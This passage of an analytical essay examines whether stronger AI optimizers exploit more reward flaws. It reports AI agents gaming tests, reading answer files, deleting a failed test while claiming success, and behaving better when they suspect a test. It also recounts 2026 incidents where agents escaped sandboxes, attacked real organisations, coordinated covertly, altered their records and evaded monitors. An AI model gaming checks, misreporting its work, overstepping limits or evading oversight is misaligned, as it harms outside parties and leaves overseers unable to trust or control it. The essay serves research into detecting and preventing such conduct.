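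Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. Their models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before finding the safe one. Their search was too narrow to find the solution the designer wanted, which is nearly the reverse of the usual account of strong optimizers, in which a wider search finds solutions the designer never considered. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix the problem, and neither did a training method that rewards varied behaviour.

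Results on the same puzzles were mixed for models that had no extra training on them. In one puzzle, which resembles CoastRunners, a boat should go round a circuit and collects reward from arrows along the way. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly stepped onto one arrow and back off it, even after writing that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed laps. It scored 48 on the hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted, compared with 13 for GPT-5-mini and −9 for the non-reasoning version of the same Qwen model.

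But the prompts didn't state the goal or the reward, so some of the poor scores may reflect confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told the non-reasoning model to complete laps, its score rose from −9 to 22. Good scores can also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, the Qwen reasoning model scored very well because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

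Reward training does not always produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how the behaviour emerges. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to the next. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples. Two models of similar ability can therefore respond differently to the same flawed reward.

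Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2026 that training for capability increases a model's attention to what the grader rewards. This could explain the increases that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured. Greater attention to the grader does not necessarily lead to cheating, because a model that works out what the tests check can also use that knowledge to do the job properly.

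### Harder tasks and larger projects

A model has more reason to use a loophole when it can't do the task honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured this by planting exploits in text-based games. While playing, the model could browse a few files, including one that held the solution and another that held the game's source code, which contained a bug. Software recorded a hack whenever the model read the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge the model's motives.

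They made three puzzles harder in five steps by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling the tiles more in a sliding-tile puzzle. For most of the five models and most of the puzzles, the rate of hacking rose with each step. Each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty had only 10 runs, so a measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The consistent rise is therefore more convincing than any single rate.

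This result makes the effect of strength harder to study, because a stronger model finds the same puzzle easier. Testing old models on old tasks and new models on new tasks would show that hacking persists, but not whether the models' strength contributed to it.

Harder tasks can also make exploits less common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used easy programming problems in one of their two settings with a faulty test and hard problems in the other. On average, the models gamed the easy problems more, probably because a program also had to pass the correct tests, and many models couldn't manage that on hard problems. A harder task can therefore prevent an exploit that still requires doing the work, but it encourages one that replaces the work, as reading the solution file did in Roth's games.

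Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on a wider set of 21 games, and the models hacked in an average of 17.2 percent of trajectories (runs of three games in a row). They reported how often each model won the games in which it didn't hack, which is a rough measure of honest ability. The correlation between honest ability and hacking is weakly positive, at about 0.33, and falls to about 0.08 without the weakest model, so honest ability is almost no help here in predicting how much a model hacks. The measure is also biased, because if a model hacks mainly in games it is losing, the games counted as honest are the easier ones.

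In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models clearly tended to reward hack less. They asked coding agents to write 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. They measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates, so an agent that passed 98 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones would have a gap of 38 percentage points.

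Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. All the models worked from the same specification, so this is close to the comparison needed to test the foresight argument, and the result goes against it.

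However, the gap also includes honest failures. One agent produced a "compiler" that was just a 2,900-line table matching the test inputs to the right outputs, which is plainly an exploit. Another might write a database whose features each work alone but break when a query combines them, a mistake that a mediocre programmer could easily make in good faith. For a user who sees only passing tests, both are unintended solutions, and better tests are the remedy for both. But the trend could come mostly from stronger models being better programmers, in which case it would be weak evidence of how readily they take shortcuts.

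The gap also grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it increased by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues point out that connections between parts multiply faster than the tests do. In their data, the short projects averaged 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, or about 96 lines per test, while the long ones averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or about 844 lines per test. The longer projects were therefore both harder and much less fully specified, and the results cannot separate the two effects.

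Zhao and colleagues let the agents revise their programs over many steps, keeping or extending the versions that passed the most visible tests. The typical gap never disappeared, and for two of the three agent systems it clearly widened late in the search. The worst cases often got worse. A more capable model and a longer search both count as stronger optimizers here, but in this experiment they had opposite effects on the gap. This is probably because a capable model is better at building what the instructions describe, whereas extra revision steps have only the visible tests to guide them.

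### Rates across released models

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on one set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent). The model was the same, so its strength cannot explain the roughly fortyfold difference. METR suggested that one contributing cause was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

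Later comparisons of many models also show that exploit rates depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and found exploit rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek's R1. The rates are much higher on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it examined on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

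In *Every Model Cheats*, the security researcher Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges. All but one of the models cheated. They looked up published solutions, read the answer files and probed the software that ran the test. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of their passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had reported much less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3 percent of logs. The difference does not establish a trend, because those audits covered different runs and NIST's figure is a share of all logs rather than of successes.

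Kouremetis then added instructions against cheating. Under the strictest version, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, and a larger share of the remaining cheating consisted of probing the test's software instead of searching the web. That shift looks like what Yudkowsky called the nearest unblocked strategy. Four models cheated more after a warning than before, but this may be chance. The study covered 1,518 runs, which works out to one attempt per model, task and prompt, so the difference between two prompts for a single model could be only one or two runs out of 23.

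The most recent figures are also the most encouraging. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results across 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so they don't end up in training data. The table combines the tracker's figures with others, including the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

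| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the exact order near the top means little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be noise.

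Newer models from the same company cheated less in both cases where the table allows a comparison. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, and Google's fell from 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0 and 19.5 percent for its Gemini 4 models. This refutes a simple version of the foresight argument, on which every gain in capability must bring more cheating. It does not show that capability reduces cheating, because companies also train their models not to cheat. A newer model therefore usually has both more ability and more alignment training, which is intended to make it behave as its developers want. Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so it is a poor match for the larger ones.

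Other tests produced different results from the table for some of the same models. The blogger peralice, whose group is building its own benchmark of tempting shortcuts, measured an average of about 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan reports 4.1 percent for both. Any cheating rate, including the tracker's 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, is specific to the tasks and instructions used in the test.

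### When a model recognizes a test

Low rates may also depend on whether a model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes an experiment with a single environment built to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when one line was added to the start of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

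The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line might also work as an instruction rather than as information. A model told that a benchmark measures behaviour could infer that it should behave well, and do so for that reason rather than because it is being tested. To check this, someone could compare the line with one that makes the same request without mentioning a test, such as a note that the user cares how the agent gets its result. If both lines lower the rate equally, awareness of a test is not the cause.

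If awareness is the cause, the 34 percent figure may itself understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test. Nobody knows in what share of the runs without the added line it already suspected one. If the share were half, and the model cheated in 7 percent of those runs, as it did with the line, it would have cheated in 61 percent of the others to average 34. A measured rate could therefore fall from one model to the next while the rate among unsuspecting runs stayed the same or rose.

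In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model's awareness of being tested shaped at least one of its choices in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it, so the estimate doesn't depend on the model mentioning its suspicion. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured rates for the effect of awareness.

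Awareness probably explains less about older models. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model whose cheating changes when the prompt mentions a test, so differences among earlier models most likely come from their training. It is unclear whether awareness affects GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating, since peralice tested only the two Claude models.

Data from real use avoids most of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents at the research organization Transluce and in a public dataset. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. One agent, for instance, deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that the conversion was complete. These figures suggest that the behaviour is not an artefact of contrived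 tests. They cannot be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because Zhang counted only severe cases and studied different kinds of misconduct.

### Finding a flaw, using it and doing harm

Most of these studies measure how often a model uses a flaw, but the foresight argument is about whether a stronger optimizer reaches flaws that its designers could not have found. An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how different the two can be. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the company set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. The exploit spread among the others within 27 minutes, and 14 percent of the agents eventually cheated, although their instructions forbade it. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

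The 14 percent figure measures how willing the agents were to use an exploit once they knew of it. It is weak evidence of how hard the exploit was to find, since one discovery was enough for all of them. With the same flaw and the same models, perhaps only one agent would have cheated if they had worked in isolation. Roth and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a single agent that remembered its earlier games. It often played several games before its first hack, but after that it almost always hacked again.

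Many of the flaws in these experiments were easy to find. Roth and colleagues planted theirs, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed settings in which the exploit takes little skill, though they acknowledge that they might miss more complicated ones. Somebody who plants a flaw has foreseen it. If stronger models exploited such flaws more often, that would show they are more willing or more able to use flaws the designers already know about. This is a real problem, but it isn't evidence that designers' foresight is failing. That evidence would have to come from flaws that nobody planted, such as those behind the lookup-table compiler or the DeepMind exploit, and show that stronger models find some that weaker models cannot.

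A newer model can exploit flaws less often than an older one while its exploits are harder to predict. Suppose an older model uses a familiar loophole in 60 percent of its runs, and a newer one, after training against cheating, uses any loophole in only 1 percent. The newer model is much better behaved on average, but if some of the loopholes it uses are ones no engineer had listed, designers will have a harder time predicting what it will do when it misbehaves.

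A lower cheating rate makes a system safer only if the cheating that remains isn't much more harmful. Gray Swan's tracker counts each run in which an agent cheated, whatever the consequences. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An agent that makes up the summary of a missing article has also cheated, but usually does less harm to others. If an agent cheats in 62.8 percent of runs and each instance costs a dollar, the average loss is 63 cents per run. If it cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and each instance costs a thousand dollars, the average loss is eight dollars.

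There is some reason to think stronger optimizers might exploit more flaws. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the UK institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity exercise to complete. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target depends on. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attack activity more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Other language models simulated everything outside the tested model, so no real system was at risk.

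AISI had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. The results therefore overstate what a user of the released product would see. They also concern GPT-6 Astra, while the 0.8 percent in Gray Swan's tracker belongs to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that may behave better in both tests. Still, across three models from one company on the same exercise, the dangerous kind of rule-breaking increased with a newer and more capable model. This is the strongest recent evidence for the foresight argument's prediction, although the three models also differ in their training.

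### Isolating strength

A released model that is "stronger" than its predecessor usually differs from it in at least four ways. It is more capable, it has had more training for reward, it has had different alignment training, and it may be better at recognizing a test. Capability makes both honest success and exploitation easier. Reward training seems to increase gaming in most cases where researchers have isolated it, alignment training presumably reduces gaming, and awareness of a test can hide it. Comparing released models measures all these effects combined.

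A better experiment would start from one family of models that share the same training data. Researchers would vary the model's size, the amount of reward training, or the number of attempts it gets at a task, one at a time. They would keep the alignment training the same or leave it out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of gaming during training to see whether it rises smoothly or jumps. A company could do this with copies of a model saved during training, which outsiders do not have for the leading models.

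To test whether stronger optimizers exploit more flaws, researchers would need to give every model the same specifications, containing only flaws that nobody planted. Stronger models find the same tasks easier, so the researchers would also need a second set matched to each model's ability, where each model can solve about half of its tasks without exploiting a flaw. If stronger models exploit fewer flaws on the fixed tasks but not on the matched ones, they do so because the fixed tasks are easier for them.

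Each model should also attempt the tasks under two sets of instructions. The first would simply ask it to do the work, to measure how often it exploits flaws unprompted. The second would ask it to find every way of scoring well without doing the work, as *Terminal Wrench* did. This would measure how many flaws the model can find, because the request largely removes the question of whether it is willing to exploit them, along with most of its incentive to behave well for an audience. To account for the model's awareness of being tested under the first set, the researchers could vary whether the prompt mentions a test, using a control line that asks for good conduct without mentioning one.

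They would then record each flaw separately rather than only counting the runs with cheating. For each flaw, they would note the weakest model that found it, how many attempts that model needed, what damage the exploit would do outside the laboratory, and whether engineers had predicted it in writing. If the foresight argument is right, stronger models will keep finding new flaws that the engineers neither listed nor blocked with general precautions.

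The experiment would need about 2,300 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between cheating rates of 1 and 2 percent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a difference between 0.1 and 0.2 percent would take about 23,500 runs of each model, and the flaws that designers find hardest to foresee may well be rarer than that.

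## The 2026 sandbox incidents under each reading

In July and August 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed several cases in which agents taking cybersecurity tests had reached the internet. In most cases, the agents then attacked real organizations. Nobody had planted the flaws, so these cases are more direct evidence about designers' foresight than most laboratory experiments are. But they were not controlled comparisons, and much of the evidence comes from the companies whose agents did the damage.

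Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text called the flag. Testers usually run them without the filters that block hacking in released products, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

### Open connections

After OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, left the machines online.

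In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

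Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also hacked an outside organization. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed this to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still addressed her concerns about sandboxing and monitoring to Meta. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI reported another incident in Irregular's environments on 4 August, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

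Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem, and mainly to one scenario. Irregular had invented a company name that happened to match a real web address. Its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the real site was not widely known. A count of designer errors should therefore treat the three AI companies' announcements as closer to one failure than three.

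The designer-error reading explains these cases well. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Its agents used weak passwords and other familiar openings, so nobody needed to predict a novel attack. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a hundred trial runs would almost certainly have missed the problem. But a technician could have found the open connection without running an agent, by testing whether the machine could load an outside web page.

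Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but that this may stop being true as models become stronger.

Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also used an open route. The Next Web (2026) reports that Kimi found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used it to cheat on a test. It attacked nobody. Frontier Security, the security company that ran the test, called this specification gaming and described the route as a leak in the sandbox. The sandbox used a framework from AISI, which replied that the framework's users were responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Either way, ordinary network settings could have closed the route.

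### Where misconfiguration is not enough

At least one incident, AISI's own, did not result from misconfiguration. AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for this test.

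Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. This supports the third reading, because the models behaved differently on the same challenge, but none could have reached outsiders without the connection. The count would be more useful with the number of runs for each model. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a comparison that Arthur Samuel rejected in 1960.

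The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious exception. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents could install software through an internal service, and OpenAI explains in its technical report that they got out by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the design had the weakness Marius Horatau criticized, a shared service with network access.

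The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the service as a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

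Agents that share what they find can be far more likely to complete an attack than isolated agents. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and a single agent has a 1 in 100 chance of managing each. An agent working alone completes all four about once in 100 million attempts, and the chance that any of 1,000 isolated agents succeeds is about 1 in 100,000. If the 1,000 agents share their findings, each step needs only one agent to succeed, and the chance of completing all four rises above 99.9 percent.

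The real steps were not equally hard or independent, but the calculation is the best account of the incident under the failing-foresight reading. A reviewer could correctly judge each barrier adequate against isolated agents and still badly misjudge the whole system. But the sceptic can use the same figures, because keeping the agents apart would have brought the chance back to 1 in 100,000, and an engineer could have done this without knowing any of the four steps.

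Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that her initial idea of what happened was fundamentally wrong. She had expected a few separate escapes, or one agent with several helpers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help others, and that they went to great lengths to alter their own records. Cotra already knew about the break-in, and hindsight should have made the details easier to guess, so her surprise is good evidence that they were hard to foresee. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack, because a sound barrier works without its designers knowing why agents will try to cross it or how many will.

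### An attack that earned no points

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Early accounts, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and much of their later effort went into fooling that check.

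OpenAI's scorer did not include the check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

OpenAI still describes the attack partly as a search for solutions. The investigators' explanation is more convincing. It is based partly on what the agents wrote about their motives, but also on the fact that agents that could already produce the flags had little reason to steal them.

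The attack was a by-product of searching for an unintended solution, but not strictly a solution itself, because it didn't raise anyone's score. William Punch's algorithm moved simulated atoms, so its search could not hurt anybody. OpenAI's agents searched by acting on real computers, so they could do damage without finding anything that scored well. Most of the theory about flawed scores concerns what happens when an optimizer reaches a high-scoring result, so it leaves out harm done during the search. A perfect scorer would not have removed the danger, since the agents were responding to a scorer they had imagined.

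Impossible tasks made the search more dangerous. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. This fits the earlier argument that a search tends to find a flaw first when the intended solution is nearly out of reach.

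It also suggests that designers can guard against a flaw without knowing what it is, by removing tasks that no model has solved or by rewarding agents for stopping and reporting that a task seems broken. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding training that rewards stopping and reporting.

### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and the records of the main message board. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators say that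 it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

These terms are open to criticism because they largely exclude evidence about OpenAI's own carelessness. The report is therefore a much better guide to the agents than to their designers. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

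The investigators used much of that credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model that drove most of the attack, so they could not rerun it under different conditions. The number of agents on the message board is probably reliable because it comes from a simple search of the records, but the account of why the agents joined depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

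### What OpenAI already knew

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is still an allegation, but OpenAI's own account supports much of it.

By mid-May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in the internal service. On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown vulnerability in it. Staff who answered the 27 June alert recognized that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. Their repairs happened to erase it, but agents had set up another by the end of 8 July.

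By late June, somebody at OpenAI could therefore have predicted the general kind of failure and some of its details, namely that agents stuck on a task would use this service to find one another and look for a way out. The exact vulnerabilities they would use in July were still unknown, but a new one in the same software was a realistic possibility. On this evidence, OpenAI's failure was partly due to poor communication, since the people deciding whether to resume the tests lacked information that their colleagues had.

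In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is a much larger concession. The appeal to hindsight is only partly fair in either version, because the staff who investigated in June had seen the message board at the time.

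OpenAI had also unintentionally helped train the behaviour. It built the research model to be persistent and collaborative, and trained it during the weeks when agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. Some agents earned reward after probing systems outside their task, and this probing became more common during one training run. OpenAI recognized the trend only afterwards, using monitors it had improved based on what it knew about the incident.

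OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The current system is probably better than the one available in July, so the estimate doesn't show that the earlier one would have been as quick. Still, OpenAI could have chosen to monitor the tests without foreseeing any particular attack.

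### Predictions from June 2026

Nobody had compared the readings' predictions before the incidents, so any comparison has to reconstruct what each side would have predicted. A sceptic in June 2026 could reasonably have expected the next serious incident to involve an open connection, a shared service or an alert that staff failed to act on. AISI had already found that advanced models could reliably escape sandboxes with common misconfigurations when asked to. The incidents at Irregular and with Kimi fit the sceptic's prediction, and so does much of what went wrong at OpenAI.

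The sceptic would also have expected a competent repair to end the behaviour, but after OpenAI's engineers blocked the routes they knew about, agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. A sceptic can reply that the repair was incomplete because it left the shared service in place, but this is easier to say in hindsight than it would have been on 6 July.

If engineers' foresight were failing, we would expect agents to get past a barrier the engineers had tested, by a route they had not listed, and then to find another route after a repair. The OpenAI case matches all of this. The other incidents fit less well, because most of them required neither an unknown vulnerability nor an unusually strong model.

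The evidence that stronger models caused more trouble is mixed. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. Its training in persistence may matter more than its size, but we can't tell whether it was more inclined to take part without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Those agents had more time to get stuck and to find the board.

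In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model was the only one that had stopped when it recognized a real target. When Anthropic later restarted that model from various points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the single good result may have been luck.

Neither of the first two readings gave reason to expect that hundreds of agents with different tasks would divide up the work and sacrifice their own chances for the group. The third reading correctly implies that each incident would need both a flaw and an agent able and inclined to use it. But that is true of almost any incident, so the reading deserves little credit as a forecast.

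### Agents that recognized a boundary

Some agents wrote that they were crossing a line but continued anyway. One agent attacking Hugging Face described its actions as "arguably unauthorized" but kept going to get a solution. Another paused on the grounds that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part.

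These agents don't fit the simplest version of either reading. OpenAI's designers had anticipated that an agent might look for another way to get the flag, and had told the agents to use only the intended vulnerability. But they mispredicted how the agents would weigh that rule against finishing the task.

A sceptic can still find an error in that prediction, because the company had trained the model and could have tested how well it followed such rules. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, which supports this view. Because OpenAI created this test after the incident, it shows that a useful precaution existed, but not that anyone knew beforehand how well it would work.

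Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 come close to the test of intent described earlier, which compares behaviour with and without a rule. Anthropic restarted the model near points where it had taken harmful actions and added a reminder to leave alone anything the task did not name. The model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The rule clearly influenced the model's behaviour, but that influence weakened after a few turns of the model's own work.

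In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn its strong claims about what Claude believed. When separate copies of Mythos 5 examined the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified about 1 percent of it as real in its reasoning.

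Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Telling it plainly that the site was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there. The designers' false prompt therefore explains some of what Mythos 5 did, but in many runs the model went ahead even after acknowledging that the prompt might be wrong.

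Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real or simulated. Anthropic has now added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain.
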